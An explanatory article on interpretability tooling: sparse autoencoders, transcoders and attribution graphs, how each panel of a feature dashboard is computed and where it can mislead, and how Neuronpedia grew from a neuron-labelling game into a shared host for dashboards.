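# Feature dashboards, Neuronpedia and the interfaces for attribution graphs

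## What features, transcoders and attribution graphs are

A feature dashboard is a web page about one internal unit of a language model. It shows the texts that activate the unit most strongly and the output words the unit makes more likely, so that readers can work out what the unit represents. Most readers work in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a neural network's behavior by analyzing its internal computation. The public website Neuronpedia hosts dashboards for many models. Since 2025 it has also hosted an interface for attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how these units affect one another while a model processes a single prompt.

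Researchers get most of the units by training a second network to extract them from the model's activity, rather than by using the model's own parts. The kind of second network they choose affects both what a dashboard can show and how exact a graph can be.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts which token comes next. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers (Qwen3-8B, a mid-sized open model, has 36). Each layer has two parts. The attention sublayer brings information into a token's vector from the tokens before it. The MLP sublayer, short for multilayer perceptron, then works on each token's vector separately. With some indices left out, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*,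 write the two steps like this:

$$x_{\text{mid}} = x_{\text{pre}} + \text{Attention}(x_{\text{pre}}), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}})$$

Each sublayer adds its output to the vector it receives, so the vector at any depth is the sum of the token's original vector and the outputs of all sublayers so far. Researchers call this sum the residual stream and say that sublayers read from it and write to it. After the last layer, the model compares the final vector with a stored vector for every token in its vocabulary. Each comparison produces a score called a logit, and tokens with higher logits are more likely to come next.

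An MLP sublayer consists of neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream and passes it through a nonlinear function (in the simplest case ReLU, which turns negative values into zero). It then multiplies its own fixed vector by the result and adds the product to the sublayer's output. The numbers the model computes along the way are called its activations.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

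Making one page per neuron works poorly because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated kinds of text. Such neurons are usually called polysemantic. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a one-layer model with 512 neurons and describe one that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, so you learn very little from knowing that it fired.

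The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. A 512-dimensional space can hold only 512 mutually perpendicular directions, but it can hold many more that are nearly perpendicular. Most concepts are absent from most texts, so these directions seldom interfere much with each other. If the hypothesis is right, a concept corresponds to a direction that involves many neurons, and each neuron contributes to many concepts.

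Bricken and colleagues tried to train a model whose neurons each respond to a single concept. They went as far as models in which only one neuron fires at a time, but the neurons stayed polysemantic. Their toy example, which explains why, has one on/off neuron and four mutually exclusive concepts, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires for the first concept only, the model predicts that case perfectly and guesses among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If the neuron fires for the first two concepts, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. Training favors the polysemantic neuron because its loss is lower. They therefore left the model as it was and decomposed its activations after training.

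### Sparse autoencoders

The tool for this is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rewrites a vector of activations as a longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the original vector from that list. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, the paper for a large set of such networks from Google DeepMind, give the two halves as

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

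The first equation is the encoder and the second is the decoder. The vector *x* holds the model's activations at one place, and each entry of *f(x)* is the activation of one feature. The function σ keeps the entries non-negative and sets most of them to zero. Common choices are ReLU, TopK (which keeps only the *k* largest entries) and JumpReLU (which keeps entries above a learned threshold). Each feature's row of *W*<sub>enc</sub> determines how strongly it responds to a given *x*, and its column of *W*<sub>dec</sub>, the decoder direction, is what it contributes to the reconstruction. Training makes the reconstruction closer to *x* while keeping the number of active features low.

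Recovering thousands of numbers from 512 has no unique answer in general. It becomes feasible only if the numbers are sparse, meaning that nearly all of them are zero. In their main run, Bricken and colleagues decomposed the 512 neurons into 4,096 features after training on 8 billion activation vectors. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* lists separate features for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. The decoder also allows an experiment called steering, in which a researcher raises one feature's value, decodes, and puts the altered vector back into the model. *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates steering with a feature for cats.

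Good reconstruction doesn't show that the learned features are the model's own concepts. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Korznikov and colleagues built artificial data from 3,200 known directions and trained SAEs with the same number of features on it. Two common designs explained about two thirds of the variance, yet only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a close match among the learned ones. The TopK design recovered nearly all of the true directions in the same setting. With a real model, nobody has a list of true directions to check against. Some researchers therefore call the learned unit a "latent" and reserve "feature" for the concept, but "feature" is the more common word on dashboards.

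### Transcoders

An SAE describes what is present at one point in the model, but not how an MLP gets from its input to its output, which anyone tracing a computation needs to know.

A researcher who has one SAE before an MLP and another after it may want to know how an early feature affects a late one. The effect passes through all the neurons in between, each with its own nonlinearity, so a measurement on one text holds only for that text. Dunefsky and colleagues imagine an early feature for Polish surnames that drives some later feature on one input. That single measurement doesn't show whether English surnames would also drive the later feature, or whether there are texts where the Polish feature fires and the later one does not.

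A transcoder keeps the SAE's equations and changes the target. It takes the MLP's *input* and predicts the MLP's *output*:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}, \qquad \text{with } \hat{y} \approx \text{MLP}(x)$$

Because it imitates the whole sublayer, the transcoder can stand in for it. The MLP's tangle of neurons drops out of the path, and what remains between an early feature and a late one is the residual stream, which only adds. The direct effect of feature *i* on the input of a later feature *j*, at the same token, is then

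$$z_i \times (d_i \cdot e_j)$$

where *d<sub>i</sub>* is the decoder direction of the first and *e<sub>j</sub>* the encoder row of the second. If feature *i* is active at 4 and the dot product is 0.5, it adds 2 to what feature *j* receives. The activation changes from prompt to prompt. The dot product comes from the weights and never changes, so it describes a standing connection. When people say that transcoders "bridge" the MLP's nonlinearity, this is what they mean: a nonlinearity is still there, but it now sits at each feature, in the decision whether to fire, and no longer between features. Effects that travel from one token to another through attention are calculable too, provided one holds the attention pattern (how much each token draws on each earlier one) at the values it had on that prompt.

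The same arithmetic works on the vectors of the input tokens. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small, Dunefsky and colleagues computed which tokens would activate it most, and got *oglu*, *owsky*, *zyk*, *chenko* and *kowski*. From these they could guess that the feature responds to surnames, mostly Polish ones, before running the model on any text.

Shi and colleagues point out that the fixed connection is a property of the transcoder, and that it holds for the model only to the extent that the transcoder imitates the model well. The formula also leaves out feature *j*'s threshold, so it doesn't establish that feature *i* made feature *j* fire.

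Transcoder features seem about as easy to interpret as SAE features. Dunefsky and colleagues judged 50 of each from Pythia-410M without knowing which was which, and found a clear pattern in 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features. Results on the trade-off between sparsity and accuracy are mixed. Dunefsky and colleagues report that transcoders match or beat SAEs, but in the first Gemma Scope release they did worse than SAEs across six layers of Gemma 2 2B.

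### Features that span layers or models

With one transcoder per layer, a concept that persists in the residual stream can appear as a new feature in each layer. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) sketches a case where three concepts persist over several layers. Separate dictionaries for each layer produce thirteen features, most of them connected by arrows that show only that a concept is still present, while a single dictionary spanning the layers produces three.

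The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) is one way to get that economy. Each feature still reads at a single layer, but it helps to predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. In the notation of Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, the paper from Anthropic that introduced the present form of attribution graphs, the features at layer ℓ and the predicted MLP output there are

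$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

The decoder has two superscripts because a CLT has a separate decoder matrix from each layer to itself and to every later layer. A 36-layer model therefore needs 666 decoder matrices, compared with 36 for per-layer transcoders, so CLTs take more compute and memory. McDougall and colleagues released SAEs and per-layer transcoders for five sizes of Gemma 3, up to 27 billion parameters, but trained CLTs only for the two smallest, at 270 million and 1 billion.

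The imitation is also still rough. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLPs of an 18-layer model with their largest CLT, the model's top prediction stayed the same on half of the test prompts, which they had chosen to exclude easy, high-confidence tokens. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a CLT for Qwen3-8B-Base in which all layers share a single limit of 360 active features per token. It left 27% of the variance in the MLP outputs unexplained, compared with 32% for a JumpReLU version, in which two in five features had stopped firing.

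A crosscoder is the more general idea, and Lindsey and colleagues treat SAEs and transcoders as special cases of it. It has one shared list of features, with an encoder and a decoder for each layer *l* that it covers:

$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{l} W_{\text{enc}}^{l}\,a^{l}(x) + b_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat{a}^{l}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}^{l}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}^{l}$$

In this basic version, a feature reads from several layers at once and helps to reconstruct the activations of each. Its direction can differ from layer to layer, and in Lindsey and colleagues' experiments it usually drifted. The layers can also come from different models. A crosscoder trained on two models together yields some features that both models share and others that only one has, which researchers use to see, for example, what fine-tuning changed. Lindsey and colleagues called their results from comparing models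 very preliminary, and they could not make sense of many of the features.

### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph shows how a model arrived at its next token on one prompt. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the features that were active, the candidate output tokens, and "error" nodes that stand for whatever the transcoders failed to reproduce. An arrow from one node to another has a number that measures the first node's direct effect on the second. The full graph is far too large to look at, so software prunes it to the nodes and arrows that matter most for the output.

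In an example from *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026), Qwen-3 14B continues "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an", although "a" is far more common in English. In the attribution graph, features for *accountant* are already active at the word "is". They feed features that promote "an", and these feed the output, so the choice of article depends on the noun that will follow it.

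With the error nodes included, the graph's version of the computation gives exactly the model's output. But Ameisen and colleagues warn that two computations can reach the same output by different mechanisms, so they test a graph by changing features in the real model and checking whether the predicted effects follow. Hanna and Ameisen did this over a set of such prompts. Setting the *accountant*-type features to zero made the correct "an" less likely. When they amplified those features but froze all the others, most of the benefit of amplifying them disappeared, which supports the claim that the route runs through the intermediate "an" features. Attention remains a gap, because a reader can see that information moved from one token to another but not why the model moved it.

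### Two questions about the interfaces

To find out that a feature is about accountants, someone has to look at the texts that activate it and the tokens it promotes, because the arithmetic doesn't show this. Hanna and Ameisen automated this step by counting a feature as relevant if it promoted the planned word or if that word appeared in 5 of its 10 top texts. Interpreting an attribution graph therefore depends on feature dashboards, whose format was developed for SAEs trained on a single layer.

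A dashboard convention carries over intact to these later methods if the panel is still present, its makers compute it the same way, and readers can draw the same conclusion from it. The last condition is easy to overlook. An SAE feature has one decoder direction, and its list of promoted tokens follows directly from that direction. But a CLT feature in the first layer of a 36-layer model has 36 decoder directions, so the dashboard's makers have to pick one or combine them. The resulting panel may look the same but mean something slightly different.

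The other question is whether shared hosting made later methods easier to adopt. In *circuit-tracer*, a paper on an open-source library for attribution graphs, Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) blame slow adoption on technical complexity. A newcomer has to decompose the model's activations with trained dictionaries, find the features that matter, display and annotate them, and verify the interpretation by intervention. Hosting makes adoption easier if a group that did not invent the method can do one of these steps with less computing, programming or expertise because a shared site already provides it. Savings from other sources don't count. For example, Google DeepMind's release of the Gemma Scope 2 weights spared others the training, but it would have done so without any website to display the features. Neuronpedia's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), the demo page for that release, is more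 relevant because it announced circuit tracing for the new transcoders on a site that already held dashboards. The work of fitting data to the host's formats counts against hosting, as do cases where a group looked at the shared site and still built its own interface.

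## The feature dashboard and how each panel is computed

Researchers made pages of this kind for neurons before they made them for features. In 2022 Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, published Neuroscope, a website with one page for each neuron in a range of language models. Each page shows the 20 passages, each 1,024 tokens long, on which the neuron fires most strongly. In one of Nanda's examples, neuron 456 in a one-layer model fires on "the" after "love" in what seem to be comments on arts and crafts blogs.

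OpenAI's neuron viewer followed in May 2023, alongside *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023). It covered all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, with a short explanation of each written by GPT-4. The data behind it included the passages that activated each neuron most, random passages from several levels of activation, and the tokens that the neuron's output weights favor. These data covered most of what later dashboards show, but neurons were a poor unit to explain. OpenAI reports that the vast majority of the explanations scored poorly. Over 1,000 neurons, roughly one in 300, had an explanation that scored at least 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match.

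In October 2023 Bricken and colleagues applied the same format to SAE features, publishing pages for the features in 90 dictionaries. Most dashboards since then have copied their layout. Callum McDougall rebuilt it as an open-source library, sae_vis, which he announced in March 2024. Members of Google DeepMind's interpretability team replied that it had saved them the effort of writing their own. *SAEDashboard* (Decode Research, 2024) is a fork of sae_vis, a separately maintained copy, for making dashboards in bulk. It processes features and tokens in batches and can write its output in the format Neuronpedia needs. It now also accepts CLTs, one layer at a time.

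### Top activations and samples from lower ranges

To fill a dashboard, the software runs the model over a fixed collection of text, feeds the activations from one place in the model into the SAE's encoder, and records every feature's value at every token. For example, the Neuronpedia page for feature 1830 in layer 6 of GPT-2 small draws on 24,576 passages of 128 tokens from the OpenWebText dataset, or about 3.1 million tokens. For each feature, the software keeps the passages with the highest values and colors each token by the feature's value at that token.

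Readers need to see the text surrounding the token a feature fires on, as well as the token itself. In one of their larger dictionaries, Bricken and colleagues found more than a hundred features that respond mainly to the word "the", each in different contexts. These features would look the same if the dashboard listed only the tokens they fire on.

The 2023 dashboards also show examples of weaker activations. For their own scoring, Bricken and colleagues divided the range between zero and a feature's maximum activation into 11 equal intervals and sampled from each. If the maximum is 11, a reader sees some texts on which the feature reached 10 to 11, some on which it reached 9 to 10, and so on. A random sample of the tokens on which the feature fires would usually be mostly weak activations, because strong ones are rarer.

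### The histogram and the firing rate

The histogram shows how many tokens produced each strength of activation. The firing rate, which Neuronpedia labels "activations density", is the share of tokens on which the feature's activation was above zero. For feature 1830 it is 0.013%, or about 400 of the 3.1 million tokens. Reading 20 top passages with one firing token in each therefore covers about 5% of the tokens on which the feature fired.

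The other 95% may look different. Bricken and colleagues measured this for a feature that responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature fires. The share of Arabic is 25% when the feature is barely active and 98% when its activation is above 5, so "Arabic script" describes the strong activations accurately but the weakest ones poorly. Bricken and colleagues argue that the strong activations matter more, because in a one-layer model a feature's effect on the output is proportional to its activation.

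Some features fire so rarely, if at all, that their dashboards have almost nothing to plot. Of the 4,096 features in the main dictionary of *Towards Monosemanticity*, 168 never fired on 100 million examples, and another 292 fired on fewer than one in a million.

### Logit effects

A histogram and a set of texts show when a feature fires. The logit-effect panel shows how the feature affects the output, and the software computes it from the weights alone.

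A token's logit is the dot product of the final residual-stream vector and the token's own output vector. An active feature adds a multiple of its decoder direction to the stream. Its effect on a token's score, per unit of activation, is therefore the dot product of the decoder direction and the token's output vector. Suppose the decoder direction is (0.6, −0.8) and the vocabulary has three tokens, with output vectors A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (−1, 1):

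$$
\begin{aligned}
A &: \; 0.6 \times 1 + (-0.8) \times 0 = 0.6 \\
B &: \; 0.6 \times 0 + (-0.8) \times 1 = -0.8 \\
C &: \; 0.6 \times (-1) + (-0.8) \times 1 = -1.4
\end{aligned}
$$

A tops the list of promoted tokens, and C tops the list of suppressed ones. If the feature has an activation of 2, it adds 1.2 to A's score and subtracts 2.8 from C's. A's score therefore rises by 4 relative to C's, which multiplies the odds of A against C by *e*⁴, or about 55.

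Only the differences between logits matter here, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Bricken and colleagues use this freedom to shift each feature's values so that the median is zero. In the example, they would add 0.8 to each value and get 1.4, 0 and −0.6. The shift changes token B's value from negative to zero without changing the model, so the order of the tokens is more informative than the signs.

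Their SAE works on the MLP's neurons, so the full calculation has a few more steps:

$$w = d\,W_{\text{down}}\,\pi\,L\,W_{\text{unembed}}$$

The decoder direction *d* has one entry per neuron, and *W*<sub>down</sub> turns it into a residual-stream vector. The model normalizes the residual stream before computing token scores. π and *L* approximate this normalization by subtracting the mean and rescaling each dimension. *W*<sub>unembed</sub> holds every token's output vector. An SAE trained on the residual stream itself doesn't need *W*<sub>down</sub>.

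Bricken and colleagues warned that the resulting list can overstate a feature's influence. The weights may be too small to matter at typical activations, other features may already have ruled out the same tokens, or the approximation of the normalization may be poor. So they also set the feature to zero throughout a passage, reran the rest of the model, and underlined each token whose prediction got better or worse. Without the Arabic feature, the model predicted the Arabic tokens less well and the period slightly better.

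They chose a one-layer model partly because the scores there are close to linear in the features. In a deeper model, the same multiplication skips every layer after the feature. Feature 1830 is halfway up GPT-2 small, so six more layers can use its output, and the panel shows none of their effects. The logit effects therefore lost some of their meaning when researchers moved from a one-layer model to ordinary ones, well before anyone made a dashboard for a transcoder.

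The strongest logit effects for feature 1830 are *boards* (1.12), *board* (0.95), *dash* (0.89), *dash* with a space before it (0.80) and *cam* (0.79). *Board*, *boards* and *cam* all complete a word that begins with "dash", so the feature may be more about what follows "dash" than about dashboards. *Lane* (0.72) is also in the top ten and completes "Dashlane", the name of a password manager, but this could be chance, since *rane*, *buck* and *ription* score about the same. The suppressed tokens, such as *psons* and *zzo*, go down to −0.75 without any visible pattern, so anything near 0.7 in this list is probably noise.

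The noise level differs between dictionaries, so a reader can't judge a logit effect by its size without looking at the rest of the list. For one feature in a dictionary of 131,072, Neuronpedia lists ten promoted tokens, all variants of "dashboard" or "dash", with a highest value of 2.17. A feature from layer 7 of Gemma 3 1B has a higher top value, 2.33, but its Neuronpedia list mixes Chinese, Korean and Malayalam characters with tokens such as *UnwrapRef* and *Saldo*.

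Not every dashboard computes the panel from weights alone. One on the site of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, has a separate list for each token of the text. The fragment *ixel* gains 4.7 where the feature's activation is 0.83, and 5.8 where it is only 0.56. Multiplying a fixed weight by the activation could not give a larger gain for a smaller activation.

### Correlated neurons and the label

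Bricken and colleagues included a list of correlated neurons to check that the SAE had found something other than a single neuron. For the Arabic feature, the closest match is a neuron that responds to a mixture of languages other than English. When they searched every neuron's top 20 texts for Arabic script, they found only one example, so someone browsing pages like Neuroscope's would have missed the feature. This list makes less sense for the residual stream, which has no neurons. The page for feature 1830 instead compares the feature with others in the same dictionary.

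The label is a short description at the top of the page, usually written by a language model. Bau Lab's course notes, *Automated Interpretability*, describe OpenAI's procedure, in which the software runs 50,000 texts through the model and uses the 20 with the highest activations to generate the explanation. A language model then uses only the explanation to guess the activations on other texts, and the score measures how well the guesses match the real values. Neuronpedia's guide to these pages, *SAE Features*, describes labels that GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4 wrote from the top activations. Visitors can vote on these labels or add their own, and only some labels have a score.

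Feature 1830 has two labels, "words related to dashboards" and "references to dashboard technology and features", but neither accounts for *cam*. Neuronpedia also has two labels for the first neuron in the first layer of GPT-2 small. The one from GPT-4 Turbo is about personal names or locations, and the one from GPT-5 is about a specific NBA player and repeated numerals. The page has no score for either, so a reader has to go back to the texts to choose between them, or to conclude that the neuron is polysemantic and each label describes part of it.

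### The page for a single prompt

The panels so far belong to a page about one feature, but sae_vis can also build a page around a user's prompt. The user picks a token in the prompt and a metric, and the software lists the features that score highest on that metric at that token. Bricken and colleagues had published something similar for 25 fixed texts, listing every feature active on each token.

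This prompt-centered page is the closest thing in the early dashboards to an attribution graph. Both start from one prompt and reduce a large number of active features to a readable few. The page's ranked list scores each feature separately, so it doesn't show whether two features appear next to each other because one drives the other, because both respond to the same word, or by coincidence. A graph's arrows show how much one feature feeds another, and pruning keeps features that contribute to the output, directly or through other features. A feature with a modest activation could therefore be essential to the graph but near the bottom of a list sorted by activation. A list from a single SAE also covers only one place in the model, while a graph can follow a computation from the first layer to the last.

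### When top activations mislead

Readers usually start with the top activations and look for a common theme. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed that a clear theme can still be misleading. They ran 624,712 sentences through BERT, an older Google model that turns sentences into vectors. The sentences came from four collections: questions from Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. They represented each sentence by a vector of 768 numbers from the final layer and treated each position in the vector as a neuron.

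Annotators then looked at sets of ten sentences and noted any pattern the sentences shared. Some sets were the top ten for a neuron in one collection, some were the top ten for a random direction in the 768-dimensional space, and some were ten random sentences. The annotators knew which collection a set came from but not whether it was a top ten or a random set. Two people judged each set.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern |
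|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% |

The patterns were easy to see, but they changed with the collection of text. On the Quora questions, neuron 221 responded most strongly to questions about the meaning of songs. Its top sentences from the Wikipedia passages began with dates and described historical events, and those from the novels described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Bolukbasi and colleagues counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four collections.

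They trace this partly to the collections, which occupy separate regions of BERT's vector space, so the top ten sentences in any direction come from a different region for each collection. Similar sentences also lie close together in that space, so the sentences furthest along a direction are likely to resemble one another even if the direction has no meaning. Differences between annotators also contributed, with one finding 0.56 patterns per direction on average and another finding 1.6.

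The software developer Simon Willison (2024) found a case of this last kind in a feature viewer that OpenAI released for its own SAEs. Feature 5140 seemed to him to mix approval from God, patients telling a doctor which medicines they take, and reports sent to the Admiralty. With a little effort you can connect them, since in each somebody answers to an authority, but you can't tell from the examples whether that connection is in the model or only in your reading.

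The result for random directions is a bigger problem for dashboards than the result for neuron 221. There is no reason to think a random direction is a unit of the model, yet its top ten sentences looked as meaningful as a neuron's. A clear theme among the top activations is therefore weak evidence that someone has found a real unit. The experiment is a limited test of SAE features, because it used one vector per sentence and nearly every neuron has some value on every sentence, whereas an SAE feature is zero on most tokens.

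Bricken and colleagues sampled examples from the whole activation range because they also worried that many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic in their top examples and reveal other meanings only at lower activations. One of them rated 412 activation intervals from 162 features and neurons on how well each fitted a single explanation, without knowing whether a page belonged to a feature or a neuron. He considered a feature quite interpretable if it scored above 8. The median score was 12 for feature intervals and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant he couldn't form a hypothesis. The higher intervals fitted better than the lower ones, so some features may still have a second meaning in their weak activations.

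Sampling from the whole range answers only part of the objection, because it varies the strength of the activation within one collection of text, while Bolukbasi and colleagues varied the collection. A feature that means one thing in web pages and another in novels would look consistent at every strength on a dashboard made only from web pages. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) addresses the choice of text by using the Pile, which combines many smaller collections. The top passages for each neuron it studied came from at least two of them. But it covers only neurons that promote one specific next token, and it leaves activations below the maximum for future work. A dashboard needs both mixed text and samples from the whole range of activations.

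Readers can also test a feature on their own text. Neuronpedia runs live models for this purpose because top examples can be misleading, according to *Announcing Neuronpedia* (Lin and Bloom, 2024). In *Beyond Top Activations* (2026), Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues observe that crowdsourced tests of neuron descriptions typically still use only the highest-activating inputs, and they consider the results unreliable for that reason.

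### Readable dashboards from untrained models

A dashboard may correctly describe when a feature fires and still reveal nothing about what the model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues tested for this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) by training SAEs on models with random weights. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and randomized them in several ways. In one, they replaced every weight matrix, including the token vectors, with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the originals. As a control, they kept the trained model but gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred.

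A 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote labels for 100 features from each SAE. It then used only the label to predict whether the feature fired on the tokens marked in a text. Only the control scored near chance, and in many settings labels for features from the random models scored about as well as labels for features from the trained ones.

Heap and colleagues looked at how many different tokens each feature responded to. In the random models, features tended to fire on one token or a few, in both early and late layers. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to more tokens. A random network has learned nothing, but it still gives each token its own vector and carries some of that information through its layers. An SAE can therefore find a feature for, say, the word "file", and its label will be easy to write and correct.

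Bricken and colleagues had run a similar control on their one-layer model and reached a more reassuring conclusion. When they shuffled the model's weights, their SAE found many single-token features, and most of the others made no sense to them. The two results are compatible, because Heap and colleagues also found fairly low scores for the random versions of their smallest models, and the gap to the trained versions narrowed as the models grew. Heap and colleagues claim that a high average label score isn't enough to show that SAEs learn something from trained models, not that SAEs learn nothing from them. They tested one family of models, mainly on one collection of text.

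Their scores also leave out the logit effects. An SAE is trained on activations, not on what the model does with them afterwards, so a match between the texts that activate a feature and the tokens it promotes can't come from the text collection alone. Bricken and colleagues also measured this match by giving Claude a feature's label and asking whether the feature promotes a given token. Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. Dashboard readers can make the same check by eye, at least in late layers, where little computation remains between the feature and the output. For early layers, the logit effects are often too noisy, and changing the feature while the model runs is a better test.

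### Five conventions

Bricken and colleagues gave every feature a name such as A/1/2357, which stands for the model, the training run and the feature's number in that run. Neuronpedia's web addresses similarly combine the model, the SAE and the feature's index, and a matching address provides a machine-readable version of each page. Researchers can cite a feature by its address, and other software can use the address to load the feature's dashboard. The address is permanent only for one trained dictionary, because a new training run produces new features with new numbers.

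Later interfaces can be compared against a list made up of this and four of the panels. The list excludes the correlated neurons panel because that panel depends on which part of the model the SAE reads. The histogram and firing rate mainly help a reader judge the samples.

| Convention | How the makers produce it | What a reader can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted top activations | Run a fixed text collection, keep the passages with the highest values, color the tokens by value | What the feature responds to most strongly in that collection |
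| Range samples | Take passages from several intervals below the maximum | Whether the same reading holds when the feature is weaker |
| Logit effects | Multiply the decoder direction by every token's output vector | Which tokens the feature promotes directly, leaving out later layers |
| Short label | A person or a language model summarizes the dashboard data | A first guess, to check against the texts |
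| Permanent address | Combine the names of the model and dictionary with the feature's number | That two people are looking at the same feature |

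## Neuronpedia as a shared host for dashboards

A permanent link to a dashboard is only useful while someone keeps the page online. OpenAI and Anthropic published dashboards for their own models on their own websites, but many researchers who train SAEs have no such site and no engineers to build one. Neuronpedia now hosts their dashboards, although Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, started it in the summer of 2023 for another purpose.

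### From a game about neurons to a host for SAEs

Lin's first version was a reference site for the neurons of GPT-2 small, built with neuron data from OpenAI and Nanda's Neuroscope. Within weeks he had turned it into a game. Each puzzle was a neuron, with the texts that activated it most strongly as clues, and players either voted for an existing explanation or wrote a new one. Later versions had pixel art, leaderboards and a shop. Lin hoped to collect enough scored explanations to fine-tune a language model to explain neurons accurately.

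*Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (Lin, 2025) reports that players submitted over 10,000 explanations, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's. The scores came from OpenAI's procedure, in which a language model tries to guess the neuron's activations from the explanation alone.

This result is weaker than it sounds. OpenAI had found that most of GPT-4's explanations scored poorly, so they were easy to beat. The players also wrote their explanations after reading the neuron's top texts, and the scorer used top texts too, so an explanation could score well and still be wrong about weaker activations. Lin noticed that the scorer often ignored context. If a neuron's top texts are "blue cat", "white cat" and "black cat", the best explanation is "'cat' after a color", but "the word 'cat'" would often score higher. Each score cost about 24 cents, which Lin paid himself at first, so he limited players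 to three new explanations a day and later to ten.

The bigger problem was the game's focus on neurons. When Lin announced the game, one risk he listed was that neurons might be the wrong unit, and Nanda and others replied that many neurons represent several things at once. Hoagy Cunningham, Logan Riggs and Aiden Ewart gave him some SAE features to add, of which about 3,000 ever fired. Joseph Bloom, an independent researcher, contributed a much larger set from 12 SAEs he had trained on the residual stream of GPT-2 small. These features became about 295,000 dashboards.

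In early 2024 Lin closed the game and turned the site into a host for SAE researchers, with Bloom advising on its direction. He writes that the game had served only one facet of one research question. He gave another reason at the time in Manifund's *Platform for interpretability researchers, especially those creating/using Sparse Autoencoders*, a request for money on a website where donors back individual projects. SAEs and automated labeling were producing so much data that researchers without good infrastructure or engineers would find it harder to contribute. (One of Lin's updates on that page puts the game's total at about 20,000 explanations, twice the later figure, and he doesn't explain the difference.)

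### How trained weights become pages

An outside researcher first trains the dictionaries and publishes their weights. The researcher then fills in a short form and gets a reply within 72 hours, according to Neuronpedia's *Upload Your SAEs*. The site's staff do the rest, in a process they describe there as "somewhat manual".

To add a new SAE, Neuronpedia's maintainers first load its weights into the site's own code. This is harder the more the SAE differs from the designs that the code already supports. A reader of *Announcing Neuronpedia* asked how long adding an SAE would take and was told one to two weeks, or possibly days for an SAE much like the ones already on the site.

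Next, the staff run the model and the SAE over a collection of text. They use SAEDashboard, the software that computes the panels, in a mode that writes data for Neuronpedia. They give it the location of the weights, a name for the set, a text dataset, the number of prompts and the number of features to process at a time. The example in *SAEDashboard* processes 64 features at a time, so a dictionary of 131,072 features would take 2,048 batches. Anyone can install the software, but the documentation describes the Neuronpedia mode as "currently only used internally".

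In 2024 Neuronpedia's staff aimed to take the text for dashboards from the model's own training data, but they often can't because many developers don't publish theirs. The dashboards for a set of SAEs for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B use a public collection called SlimPajama. Neuronpedia's page for one of these features lists a sample of 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens each, the same size as the OpenWebText sample for feature 1830 in GPT-2 small. The firing rates on the two pages therefore come from the same amount of text, drawn from different collections. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that a neuron's apparent meaning can change with the collection, so differences between features from two models on Neuronpedia may partly reflect the text used.

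The activations then go into a database, which keeps only a selection for each feature. In March 2025 it held over 3 billion activations for over 60 million features, or about 50 per feature. A language model then writes a label for each feature. Lin and Bloom wrote in 2024 that the labels were "not currently amazing". Newer pages show which model wrote the label and let visitors generate another. For the Llama feature, GPT-4o mini wrote "references to the process of uploading files or media".

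Each finished page then gets an address, such as one with the parts *gpt2-small*, *9-res-jb* and *21474*, which identify feature 21474 in the SAE that Joseph Bloom (JB) trained on the residual stream (RES) at layer 9 of GPT-2 small. Neuronpedia's documentation page *Sparse Autoencoder* defines a set as the SAEs that one method produced for the same part of the model at different layers. A release contains one or more sets and usually corresponds to a paper. RES-JB is a set of 12 SAEs, one for each layer of GPT-2 small. The scheme assumes that each SAE belongs to a single layer, but it allows features that don't come from an SAE, and the current interface uses the broader word "source".

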